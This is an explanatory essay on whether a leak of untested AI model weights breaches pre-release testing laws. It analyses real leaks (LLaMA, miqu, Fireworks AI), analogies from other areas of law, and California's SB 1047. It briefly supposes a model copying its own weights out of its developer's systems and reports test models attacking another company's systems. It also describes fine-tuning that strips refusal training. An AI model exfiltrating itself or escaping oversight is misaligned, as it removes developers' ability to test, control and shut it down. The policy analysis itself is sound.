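# Whether a leak of untested AI model weights counts as an unauthorized release

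## What a weight leak is and why it troubles testing rules

A weight leak is any transfer of an AI model's weights to outsiders without the developer's authorization. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Weights can leak through hacking, an insider or a mistake, and possibly through the model's own actions.

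Leaks raise a legal problem because some laws and bills in the United States and the European Union require, in some form, that developers test powerful models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. Such a rule suits a developer that finishes its tests and then uses the results to decide whether to release the model. If the weights of a half-tested model appear on the internet, the public can get the model although nobody at the company chose to release it. The company may have broken the rule, or it may only have been the victim of a theft. The answer depends on how the statute defines release, what was leaked and how the leak happened.

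### Why nobody can take leaked weights back

A weights file is a long list of numbers. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B. They begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012, and the whole model has about 70 billion of them. The program that runs the weights is short, under 300 lines for Llama 3. It turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers, multiplies those lists by the weights and adds up the products. It repeats the multiplication and addition many times to produce numbers that stand for the next word.

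Training searches for weights that make those predictions good. The computer starts with random numbers, compares the model's output with the real next word, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have helped, and repeats the process. For a large model, this takes many powerful computers a long time, and the result is the file of weights. Someone who copies that file gets what the developer paid for without needing the training data or the engineers.

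Howard, a critic of the Californian testing bill SB 1047, points out that a released model cannot technically be confined to one group of people, because anyone who receives the files can copy them. File-sharing networks make copying even harder to control. On BitTorrent, the best-known of these networks, everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others, so there is no central copy that a court could order removed. A developer can persuade a website to delete the weights, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's disks. A leak is slightly easier to contain if a thief keeps the weights private, since police could in principle seize a lone copy, though the developer could not know that it was the only one.

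A leak also removes most of the model's protection. Many people use models that stay on the developer's servers, where software can screen each request for signs of misuse and each answer before the user sees it. Staff can close the account of someone who keeps asking for help with a crime, and if they find a fault in the model, they can replace it for everyone at once. None of these safeguards are in the weights file, so someone who runs a leaked copy at home runs it without filters or monitoring.

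Developers do build one safeguard into the weights, by training the model to refuse harmful requests. This safeguard stays in the weights if they leak, but whoever holds them can easily remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model a little further. Howard gives the example of Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that dismissed reports of detention camps for Uyghurs as a lie. Another group fine-tuned it for roughly 0.03% of its original training time, and the new version described the camps and estimated that they held a million or more people. Howard concludes that a few hours on one modest computer can change any model's behaviour entirely. "Entirely" is probably too strong, and political censorship is different from a refusal to help with a weapon. Still, removing refusals has become routine. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported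 that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safety filters.

Howard argues that weights on a disk harm nobody and that harm begins only when someone builds a system that uses them. He concludes that the law should regulate the people who deploy models and leave the release of weights alone, especially since most harmful uses are already crimes. His premise is correct, and his proposal makes sense for a bank or a hospital that runs a published model, but it helps much less after a leak. The people who deploy leaked weights may be anonymous or abroad, and a duty to test first will not slow down someone planning a fraud. The law can therefore reliably require a test only before the weights leak.

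### Testing mandates, triggers and security duties

A testing mandate requires a developer to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, before a specified event, called the trigger. In American state laws, the trigger is usually deploying the model, which roughly means making it available to third parties. In the European Union, it is placing the model on the market.

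Nobody can enforce a rule of this kind until its trigger occurs. A developer could leave a trained model untested on its own servers for ten years without breaching the rule. If the trigger occurs before the tests are finished, the developer is immediately in breach. Completing the tests a week later may still give the public very useful results, but it does not cure the breach, because the rule required the tests before the trigger.

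A security duty requires the developer to protect the weights from unauthorized access or transfer for as long as it holds them, whatever stage the testing has reached. A company can break this duty by losing a model it has tested thoroughly, and it can lose an untested model without breaking the duty if its protections met the legal standard but the thieves got past them. A law with a security duty therefore covers carelessness with weights even if it doesn't treat a leak as a release. A law with only a testing mandate applies to a leak only if the leak itself counts as the trigger for that mandate.

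An invented company makes this easier to think about. Fernhill has finished training a large model, and the law forbids it to deploy the model before testing it. It has tested for help with cyberattacks. It has not started on biological weapons, and the filters it means to put around the model at launch do not exist yet. No customer has used the model. One morning the complete weights appear on a file-sharing network, and by evening thousands of people have them. There are six ways this could have come about:

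- Variant A: hackers working for a foreign state break into Fernhill's systems and copy the weights, and a copy later surfaces on the network.
- Variant B: an employee with legitimate access posts the weights, against company rules.
- Variant C: an engineer makes an error in the settings of a storage system, which leaves the weights open to anyone who finds the address, and a stranger finds it.
- Variant D: Fernhill gives the weights to an outside researcher whom it has approved, under an agreement not to share them, and the researcher passes them on.
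- Variant E: the model, working as an agent with access to Fernhill's computers, copies its own weights to a machine outside (self-exfiltration).
- Variant F: Fernhill's managers want the model out without the remaining tests, so they leave the weights unguarded on purpose and wait for somebody to take them.

The public faces the same danger in every variant, because the same people have the same untested file. The variants differ in Fernhill's part in the leak. In variant A, the company may have done everything it could reasonably be asked to do. In variant F, it has effectively released the model, and a law that excused all leaks would excuse this one too.

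In Variant D, Fernhill chose to send the weights to a researcher outside the company before the tests were complete. The trigger might therefore have occurred either when the researcher received the file or when it leaked to the public. A regulator could decide that the leak was not Fernhill's act and still find that the earlier transfer was a breach.

### Losses that are not weight leaks

News reports use "leak" and "theft" for several kinds of loss in which the weights never leave the developer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, experienced most of these kinds of loss in 2026.

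In March, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system made uploaded files public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*, this exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including details of a model that Anthropic had not yet released. Nolan (2026) first reported the story in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. Although the files described the model and did not contain its weights, the mechanism is the same as in variant C, and the same wrong setting could plausibly expose a store that holds weights.

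The same month, a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). This code is the software around the model. A rival can use it to learn how the tool works, but cannot run Claude with it.

Stolen access comes closer to the danger of a weight leak. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its release, apparently through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, and said it was investigating. A security executive told the magazine that thousands of people across those companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Such intruders can misuse a model, but it runs on servers they don't control, so the developer can review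 their requests and, once it finds them, shut them out.

In distillation, a company asks someone else's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This doesn't require a break-in. Anthropic accused Chinese firms of extracting Claude's capabilities this way through networks of accounts, and IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026) reported in September that American agencies had made a similar charge against six companies. The new model has its own weights. It may share many of the original's abilities, but any duty to test it before release falls most naturally on whoever trained it.

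There is no confirmed example of variant E. The nearest event was in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal test attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack, and *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described it. The models broke into another company's systems rather than stealing their own weights.

### The leaks on record

The best-known weight leak is that of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023, the largest of which had 65 billion weights. Meta did not publish the weights but let researchers apply for a copy, which it granted case by case under a licence for noncommercial research. In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and it spread quickly. CyberScoop found the model on several torrents and a request on Meta's own GitHub page to add the torrent link there. According to VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful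 Large Language Model Leaks Online*, no major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public before.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told VICE that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it stood by its way of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline, but this had little effect on the torrents. By 8 March, according to Fortune (2023), anyone could download the model, tamper with it and deploy it however they liked.

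Three months later, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the U.S. Senate (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the "leak", a word they put in quotation marks. They complained that Meta had handed out a downloadable model with minimal protections and "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, and what it had done to prevent public dissemination. They also asked whether Meta had assessed beforehand the risk of copies reaching anyone else, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an interface or a restricted environment of its own, which could have kept the weights on Meta's systems.

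The two senators came close to saying that a foreseeable leak is a release, but they did not call it unlawful or cite any testing rule that Meta had broken. Their evidence of harm was modest. It included automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA, which went offline soon after launch because it gave wrong and troubling answers. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message from a pretend son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused. This is a slightly unfair comparison of the two companies' care, because ChatGPT is a finished product trained to refuse such requests and LLaMA was a raw model meant for research. But it accurately describes what a leak gives people, since they downloaded the raw model.

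A similar thing later happened to Mistral, a French developer. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to them on 4chan the same day. The Decoder described early community tests in which the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, and one benchmark on which it lost only to GPT-4. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the model's origin and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reported.

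The leaked copy was quantized, meaning that its weights were stored at lower precision so the model would run on cheaper machines, but other users soon circulated an unquantized version. The leaked copy also carried a watermark, which may help a company trace a copy but not recover it. Mensch does not seem to have wanted it back. He appears to have commented under the files that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still up when VentureBeat wrote about the leak. He had little reason to worry, because the model was an old one that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2, and by his own account the company had distributed it "quite openly". A developer that lost its best unreleased model would be unlikely to react this way.

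The miqu leak is variant D with a customer's employee in place of the researcher. LLaMA, which Meta had sent only to approved outsiders, is very probably variant D as well. Yet in both cases some people suspected something closer to variant F. The senators remarked that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success, and some miqu users speculated that Mistral had secretly leaked the model itself. Nothing has come out to support either suspicion, but outsiders had no good way to test them. The developer holds much of the evidence that would show whether it was betrayed or complicit, such as access logs and internal messages.

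The clearest case from 2026, at Fireworks AI, is smaller and less certain. The company runs models on its own machines for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it discovered an intruder using its internal credentials, and at first it said it had no evidence of access to customers' models. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the company corrected this on 9 November, saying the intruder had reached passwords and keys, datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives the phrase as "incomplete models". A second intrusion, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud provider and affected more customer data. Fireworks hired investigators and notified the police and the affected customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during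 October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that it has also been revoking the compromised credentials.

It is hard to judge how serious a weight leak this was. "Incomplete" could mean fragments of files, which may be useless, or models that had not finished training, which would run. There is no report of the weights appearing in public, and Fireworks connects the intruders with a trade in stolen access to models, which does not require the weights. The case still matters for Fernhill for two reasons. A hosting company held the weights, so a developer with excellent security could still have lost them. And about five weeks passed between the discovery of the break-in and the public statement that it had reached weights. If a leak triggers a testing mandate, a developer could be in breach for that long before finding out.

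No testing mandate is known to have covered any of these models. When LLaMA and miqu leaked, neither the European Union nor any American state had such a law in force for models of this kind, and SB 1047 was still before the Californian legislature when Howard criticised it in June 2024. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied by October 2026, but nobody has publicly identified the models that the intruders reached at Fireworks. Fireworks sells access to open models, so many of its customers' weights are presumably adapted from models that anyone can already download. Such adaptations are usually far smaller projects than the training runs these laws target. So none of the three leaks gave a regulator or a court occasion to rule on Fernhill's position.

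## Whether losing something counts as releasing it

No court is known to have ruled on leaked weights, so anyone who thinks that Fernhill broke the testing rule has to argue it from first principles. The argument has four steps:

1. The rule forbids a developer to make an untested model available to outsiders.
2. After the leak, the untested model is available to outsiders.
3. That availability is attributable to the developer.
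4. Therefore the developer has broken the rule.

The argument uses "available" in two senses. Step 1 refers to a company making a model available, while step 2 refers to the model being available, however that happened. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which has to connect the two senses.

Step 1 depends on the trigger. Howard complained in 2024 that the draft of SB 1047 used both "deploy" and "release" without defining either. He defined releasing a model as providing its weights and code to a third party, free or for money, and deploying it as building and running a system that uses them, whether inside or outside the company. If a statute used "deploy" in Howard's sense, leaked weights on a file-sharing network would not be deployed until someone ran them, and Fernhill would not be the one deploying them. But Fernhill might have deployed the model weeks before the leak, when its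 staff began using it at work.

Step 2 is true of all six variants by the evening of the leak, when thousands of people have the file. It is less clear before then. In variant A, the foreign state may hold the weights for months before a copy surfaces, so one very capable outsider has the model while the public cannot get it. In variant E, the model may have copied itself to a rented server that nobody has looked at yet. A rule about availability "to the public" would not apply in either situation until the file spread, but a rule about availability to any third party might apply at once.

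The variants differ at step 3. In variant D, Fernhill sent the file to the researcher, and in variant F its managers wanted the file to get out. Variants B and C both involve employees. Courts have long held employers answerable for what staff do in the course of their jobs, including mistakes, but they hesitate more when an employee defies orders for private reasons. The engineer who got the storage settings wrong was doing the company's work, unlike the employee who posted the weights. In variant A, Fernhill's only connection with the leak is whatever it failed to do to stop the hackers. In variant E, no person copied anything. The model is not a legal person, so a court would probably treat the event like a runaway machine in a factory and ask what the owner had to do with it.

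### Three meanings of one word

Step 3 needs a stronger or weaker connection depending on what "release" means, and the word has at least three meanings in ordinary English. A zookeeper releases a wolf by opening the cage. If the keeper forgets to latch the gate and the wolf walks out, people will say the keeper let it out. When a pipe bursts at a chemical works, the incident report will record a release of chlorine even if nobody did anything wrong.

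On the act reading, a developer releases weights only by deliberately putting them within outsiders' reach, such as by publishing or sending them. On the fault reading, it also releases them when they get out as a foreseeable result of its conduct, including carelessness. On the outcome reading, weights are released whenever they get out, whatever the cause. All six variants are breaches on the outcome reading, but only the handover in variant D and the plot in variant F are clearly breaches on the act reading. Applying the fault reading requires investigating how Fernhill guarded its weights.

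Lawmakers and courts have adopted each of these readings for other things that get out: patient records, defective products, tax data and toxic waste.

### Stolen laptops and products that nobody sold

A federal appeals court bluntly stated the act reading in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (Oldham, 2021). The cancer centre had lost patient data three times. In 2012 someone stole a faculty member's laptop, which had no encryption or password and held records on 29,021 people. The same year a trainee lost a USB drive with records on more than 2,000 people, and in 2013 a visiting researcher lost another with records on nearly 3,600. The centre reported all three losses to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which fined it $4,348,000, including $3 million for disclosing patient data without permission.

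The department's regulation defined disclosure as releasing, transferring, giving access to or divulging information outside the organisation that holds it. The department's administrative law judge defined "release" as the act of setting something free. Although this definition requires an act, he then considered only the outcome and concluded that any loss of patient data was a release, whether or not an outsider ever saw it.

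The appeals court threw out the fine. Judge Andrew Oldham wrote that the four terms in the definition suggest an active participant, and that it "defies reason" to say a victim of theft acts to disclose information. He added that information counts as disclosed only if it reaches someone outside the organisation. The government conceded that it could not prove any outsider had received the records.

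Fernhill could not use the points about recipients, because thousands of outsiders have its file. Its defence would be that it did not act to release the file, and in variant A that would be a good defence. It might succeed even if Fernhill's security was poor. The stolen laptop had no password, but this made no difference to the disclosure charge. The department had charged the lack of encryption under a separate rule, and lost on that charge too. That rule required only "a mechanism" for encrypting data, and the centre had one, since it had issued staff with encryption devices, trained them and made them sign an agreement to encrypt. The fact that three people failed to use the mechanism did not prove that the centre lacked one.

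The opinion gives Fernhill less support in variant C. In a footnote, Oldham accepted that an organisation can disclose data without knowing it, for instance by emailing records to the wrong John Doe, though the act must still be the organisation's own. If Fernhill's engineer switched a storage folder to public, believing that it held only harmless files, the case is very like the misdirected email. If the folder was public from the start and the engineer forgot to close it, the case looks more like the lost USB drive. Under the act reading, the first mistake may count as a release and the second as a loss, even though they are equally careless and dangerous. It is hard to see why a testing rule should distinguish between them.

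The case also does not resolve variant B, because nobody at the cancer centre deliberately gave records to a stranger. Posting the weights is certainly an act, but a court would still have to decide whether it was Fernhill's act. In variant F, leaving the weights unguarded so that somebody will take them counts as providing access if a regulator can prove that this was the plan.

The decision binds federal courts in only three states, and it concerns one regulation. *The M.D. Anderson Case and the Future of HIPAA Enforcement* (Dissent, 2021) relays the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's view that the court had found real flaws in the department's approach but that parts of the opinion were unrealistic and went too far. The reasoning also depends heavily on the particular verbs in the regulation. Oldham acknowledged this when he told the department that it could propose a broader rule.

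European product liability law also supports the act reading. The European Union's 1985 directive makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but a producer is not liable if it proves that it did not put the product into circulation. The replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and a manufacturer is still not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing on the market means the first supply for distribution, consumption or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, so Fernhill does not place a model on the market when a hacker uploads its weights.

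This defence is striking in such a strict law. Under the directive, how careful the manufacturer was is generally irrelevant, but to be liable, the manufacturer must still have done something to send the product into the world. A law can therefore require an act without requiring fault.

The defence might not protect Fernhill, though. According to the recitals in the text from the Council of the EU (2024), placing on the market is normally the moment when a product leaves the manufacturer's control, and leaked weights have left it. This probably would not help a claimant, because "normally" describes ordinary sales and a recital cannot rewrite a definition. "Putting into service" is a bigger problem for Fernhill. A product is put into service when somebody first uses it commercially in the Union before anyone has placed it on the market, and the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes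 a company that develops a product for its own use. If Fernhill's engineers in Dublin had been writing company software with the model, Fernhill may have put it into service long before the hackers arrived. In that case, it would lose the defence. A claimant would still have to prove that the model was defective and caused the damage, but Fernhill could not then reduce its liability because a third party had contributed to the harm.

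For weights, the best argument for the act reading is that a testing mandate usually carries penalties, and the principle of fair notice lets the state punish people only for breaking a rule whose meaning they could have known beforehand. A company that reads "do not release a model before testing it" learns that it must not publish the model, but not how well it must secure its servers, and it would not expect a theft to count as its own offence. Oldham would not let HHS widen its rule in the middle of a case, and he also objected that the department treated similar cases differently. It had imposed no penalty on another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, after an employee lost an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients in a burglary. The department also got the size of the fine wrong, applying a yearly cap of $1.5 million where the statute allowed $100,000, as Covington's *M.D. Anderson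 Wins Appeal Over $4.3 Million HIPAA Penalty* (2021) explains. A regulator that decided after each weight leak whether "release" covered it would invite the same complaints.

This is a strong argument about how to read an unclear law. It is much weaker as an argument about what the law should be, because a legislature can give enough notice by adding a few words about theft and accident. The developer is also a crime victim in only some of the variants. The description fits A and, up to a point, B, but in variant C there may have been no crime until a stranger downloaded the file, and in variant F the supposed victim arranged the leak. Even a developer who is a victim may have been careless, like a bank that leaves its vault open overnight.

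### The hacked tax agency

European data protection law emphasizes carelessness. In July 2019 the Bulgarian media revealed that someone had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and that personal data from them was on the internet. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, whom the court papers call VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510), saying she feared that somebody would misuse her data, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The first court dismissed her claim because outsiders had carried out the attack and she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a level of security "appropriate to the risk".

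The CJEU answered this in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), which *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes as its first judgment specifically on those security requirements. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. The regulation sets up a system for managing risk rather than eliminating it, and an organisation's right to show that its measures were appropriate would mean little if every breach proved that they were not.

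An attack by outsiders is not an excuse by itself either. The judges held that a breach by cybercriminals is not attributable to the organisation unless the organisation made it possible by failing in one of its duties under the regulation. This is step 3 of the argument against Fernhill, with a test for applying it. The organisation must also prove that its security was appropriate. National courts must identify the risks and how serious the consequences could be, then assess whether the actual measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. Good intentions are not enough, and an expert's report cannot decide the matter automatically.

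This test gives sensible answers when applied to weights. In variant A, Fernhill would have to show that its defences were appropriate for a file that foreign states want. That is a high standard, but a careful company could meet it even though the hackers got in. In variant B, a court would ask why one employee could copy the whole file without anyone noticing. Fernhill could not easily call that employee an outsider, because the GDPR's definition of a third party excludes people authorised to handle data under the organisation's direct authority. In variant C, Fernhill would find it very hard to defend leaving the file in an open storage folder. In variant D, the court could ask, as the two senators asked Meta, whether the researcher could have used the model on the company's own systems. In variant E, the outcome would depend on why a model under test had the access it needed to copy itself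 out.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps in variant F, where the developer holds most of the evidence. When Fernhill has to prove that its protection was appropriate, a regulator can rule against it without finding an incriminating email if Fernhill cannot explain why the weights were unguarded.

The fault reading is appealing because it sorts the variants roughly as most people would and clears a careful developer. But the Bulgarian case supports it less than it first seems to. The judges applied an express security duty, with its own standard, and asked whether the agency had met it. They did not stretch the word "disclosure" to cover negligence. A rule that only requires testing has no security standard, so a court that found a careless developer guilty of "releasing" its model would be adding a security duty and would have to invent what that duty requires.

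If a release is any foreseeable escape, nearly every theft counts as one, because any developer of a powerful model can foresee that somebody will try to steal it. Even careful developers would then be liable. To avoid this, the rule has to cover only leaks that reasonable protection would have prevented. A legislature that wants such a rule would do better to write an explicit security duty. It should also be cautious about borrowing the reversed burden of proof, which is easier to accept in a claim for €510 than in a case about a large penalty.

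### Spills and escapes

American environmental law uses the outcome reading. Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), usually called Superfund, in 1980 to deal with sites contaminated by hazardous substances. EPA's *Definition of "release"* reproduces the statutory definition, which lists ways for a substance to get into the environment. The list includes pumping, pouring and dumping, which somebody has to do, but also leaking, escaping and leaching, which can happen without anyone acting.

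In the health regulation on patient records, "release" appears alongside "transfer" and "divulging", and Oldham used those words to interpret it. In CERCLA, "release" applies even when a drum fails by itself. Lawyers therefore cannot tell from the word alone what "release" requires.

Under CERCLA, the owner and operator of a facility must pay the government's clean-up costs after a release and compensate for damage to natural resources. A threatened release is enough if it makes somebody spend money on a response. Rumsey and Daneker note in *CERCLA Liability* that a claimant does not have to prove a breach of care, because liability is strict.

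An owner is not liable if it proves that the release and the damage were caused solely by an act of God, an act of war, a third party, or some combination of them. The third party must not be the owner's employee or agent, or anyone whose act was connected with a contract with the owner. The owner must also prove that it took due care with the substance and took precautions against the third party's foreseeable acts.

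If a legislature copied this for weights, Fernhill would clearly be liable in most of the variants. Employees caused the leaks in B and C. The researcher in D had an agreement with Fernhill, which could not shift liability away from Fernhill, although Fernhill could ask the researcher to reimburse it. E involves only Fernhill's own property and no third party. Fernhill's managers planned F. Only variant A offers a real defence, and Fernhill would have to prove that it took care, much as the Bulgarian agency did. Fault would therefore still matter in a theft, even under a law based on the outcome reading.

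The act-of-war defence would probably not help a company that had lost its weights to a foreign state, since hackers who quietly copy a file look much more like spies than an attacking army. CERCLA does not define "act of war", and Bloomberg BNA (2014) reported that courts had almost never accepted the defence until a ruling that year on the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Applied to weights, the outcome reading rests on the purpose of a testing mandate, which is to find out what a model can do before strangers have it, while there is still time to fix it or keep it back. Once copies are circulating, that chance is permanently lost. The thousands of people who downloaded Fernhill's model can ask it about biological weapons, and the people they might harm are no safer because the first copy was stolen. The developer is also the only party that could have protected the file. Finally, an outcome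 rule is easy to apply, since a regulator needs to establish only that the model is out and that the tests were unfinished.

All of this shows that a leak is as bad as a release, but not that it is one. If burglars empty a gun dealer's locked safe, the town faces the same danger as if the dealer had sold them the guns without the required checks, but nobody charges the dealer with an illegal sale. The rule on checks governs the dealer's decision to sell, and a testing mandate likewise governs the developer's decision to release a model. Under the outcome reading, a developer can breach the mandate without making any such decision. A large model remains untested or partly tested for some time after its training ends, and during that time Fernhill could be testing as fast as anyone can and still fall into breach overnight because of a burglary. The delay at Fireworks AI suggests that it might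 not find out for weeks.

Irreversibility is an awkward reason to copy CERCLA. That law makes owners pay whether or not they were careless, because contaminated ground needs cleaning and someone has to pay for it. Its punitive damages depend on conduct. Someone who refuses without sufficient cause to carry out an ordered clean-up may owe up to three times what the refusal cost the public fund. Nobody can clean up leaked weights, so the case for making a careful developer pay must rest on compensating people who are harmed, which is separate from whether the developer broke a testing rule. If the aim is to prevent leaks, a duty to guard the weights addresses it directly.

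For a testing mandate that carries penalties and uses a verb like "deploy" or "make available", courts are therefore most likely to adopt the act reading. Fernhill would be in breach over the handover in variant D, if the rule counts a single researcher as an outsider, and over variant F, if the plan came to light. Variant C could go either way, and Fernhill would have a good defence in A, B and E. Lawmakers have used broader wording in other laws. CERCLA includes "leaking" and "escaping", and the GDPR's definition of a data breach expressly covers accidental losses and unauthorised access. When a testing law contains no such words, a developer can fairly argue that the legislature deliberately left them out.

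## California's vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, contained wording of that kind in its rule on reporting accidents but not in its rule on testing. The State Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it the next day (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and California later enacted a different bill, SB 53. Because SB 1047 never became law, no court has had to apply it, and its effect on leaks can only be argued from its text.

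The bill applied to a "covered model", which for newly trained models meant one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power worth over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Suppose that Newsom had signed the bill, and that Fernhill had used more than 10^26 operations and computing power worth $200 million.

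### The duties in order

Before training began, the developer had to set up reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections against unauthorized access to the model, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the model's risks, including "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as skilled adversaries with significant resources who combine methods such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception. This definition fits the foreign state in variant A. Fernhill, though a private company, would therefore have had to plan for foreign spies, but it could still have argued that its protections were reasonable and the spies got past them anyway.

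Before training, the developer also had to be able to shut the model down and had to adopt a written safety and security protocol with a testing procedure. The developer had to re-evaluate its protections every year, which would make little sense if they could lapse once training was over, as a very literal reading might suggest.

The testing duty applied before a developer used the model for anything not exclusively related to training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law, or made it available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". The developer first had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Fernhill had not finished the assessment of critical harm, because it had not started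 testing for biological weapons risks.

A separate provision banned both events if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A developer could break this ban even after completing every test.

Finally, the developer had to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Incidents included theft, "inadvertent release" and "escape" of the weights, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. "Escape" seems to fit variant E, in which the model copies itself out. *Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed reading by the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, takes an incident to mean something caused by the developer's failure to take reasonable care. The definition contains no such condition, so a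 careful developer would have had to report a theft too.

The reporting duty fell on the developer, not on companies that host models for others. If a host like Fireworks AI had lost Fernhill's weights and taken weeks to tell Fernhill, the 72-hour reporting period might not have started until then.

### Whether a leak would have broken the testing duty

The phrase "foreseeably public" is the best evidence that a leak would count, because theft of a powerful model is foreseeable, and so is publication by the thief. The phrase was added late, as the June text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) has only "commercial or public use". The duty also lacked a word such as "knowingly", and the phrase "inadvertent release" shows that the drafters thought a release could happen by mistake.

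The committee had also removed the word "refrain", which would have helped Fernhill. An earlier version of the bill told developers to refrain from putting dangerous models into public use. The committee worried that this only required developers to try their best, so it substituted a flat prohibition. A company that loses its weights in a burglary has certainly refrained from publishing them, but it is less clear that it has obeyed a prohibition on making them available.

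On the other side, "foreseeably" describes the use, and the developer still has to make the model available. On this reading, the phrase only widens the audience that counts. It would fit a case like LLaMA, where Meta could have claimed it never made the weights available to the public, but their spread beyond the approved researchers was arguably foreseeable.

SB 1047 also listed theft, inadvertent release and escape separately, as incidents to report. If every leak already counted as making the model available, one might expect the testing duty to mention leaks as well. This inference is fairly weak, because one event can fall under two rules. For example, a driver may have to report a crash and also be guilty of careless driving.

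Other provisions are stronger evidence against treating a leak as a breach. The developer had to keep its test records for as long as the model was available for commercial, public or foreseeably public use, plus five years. Leaked weights stay available indefinitely, so the developer might have to keep the records forever. The developer also had to file a statement of compliance within 30 days of first making the model available. If a theft counted as making the model available, the deadline could pass before the developer discovered the theft.

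The ban on unreasonable risk is the hardest provision to reconcile with the argument that a leak is a breach. Suppose Fernhill had finished its tests, found that the model gave real help with biological weapons, and locked it away. If a theft then made the model "available", Fernhill would be in breach of the ban even though it had done what the bill required. The drafters can hardly have intended this.

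A court would therefore probably have found no breach of the testing duty in variants A, B and E. Variant F would have been a breach if the Attorney General could prove the plan. Variant D would have depended on whether wider circulation was foreseeable when Fernhill sent the file, given the recipients it chose and the controls it imposed. Variant C is the closest case. Switching a storage folder to public arguably counts as making its contents available, and public use is foreseeable from that moment. The bill's "foreseeably public" wording makes a breach more likely here than it would be under a plain rule against releasing untested models.

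If Fernhill's staff had already been using the model at work, the Attorney General would not have needed to show that a leak is a release. Writing company software with a model is neither training nor evaluation, so Fernhill would have had to complete its assessment before the first engineer did so, and it would have been in breach for weeks before the leak. Whether a leak is a release matters only for weights that leak while the developer is still training or evaluating the model. A file stolen halfway through training might not have belonged to a covered model, because the training might not yet have passed 10^26 operations.

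Internal use makes it easier to prove a breach, but not necessarily to obtain a penalty, because the bill tied its main penalty to harm or danger from the violation itself. In variant A, the hackers would have taken the file whether or not Fernhill's engineers were using it. In variant E, by contrast, if the model escaped while doing ordinary company work that nobody had assessed it for, the missing assessment may well have contributed to the escape.

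### What a full shutdown could not reach

The power to carry out a "full shutdown" would have done almost nothing about the leak. The final definition covered the training of the model, and the model and its derivatives where the developer controlled them. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the file on the network was still within the bill's definitions, but Fernhill did not control it. If Fernhill had switched off every machine it owned, thousands of strangers would still have been using their copies, and Fernhill would not have breached the shutdown duty by failing to stop them. Variant E is a partial exception, because if the model had copied itself to a server rented on Fernhill's account, Fernhill could probably have shut that copy down.

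The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down machines a customer used to train or run models, but only if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so most people with a leaked copy would have stayed well below that limit.

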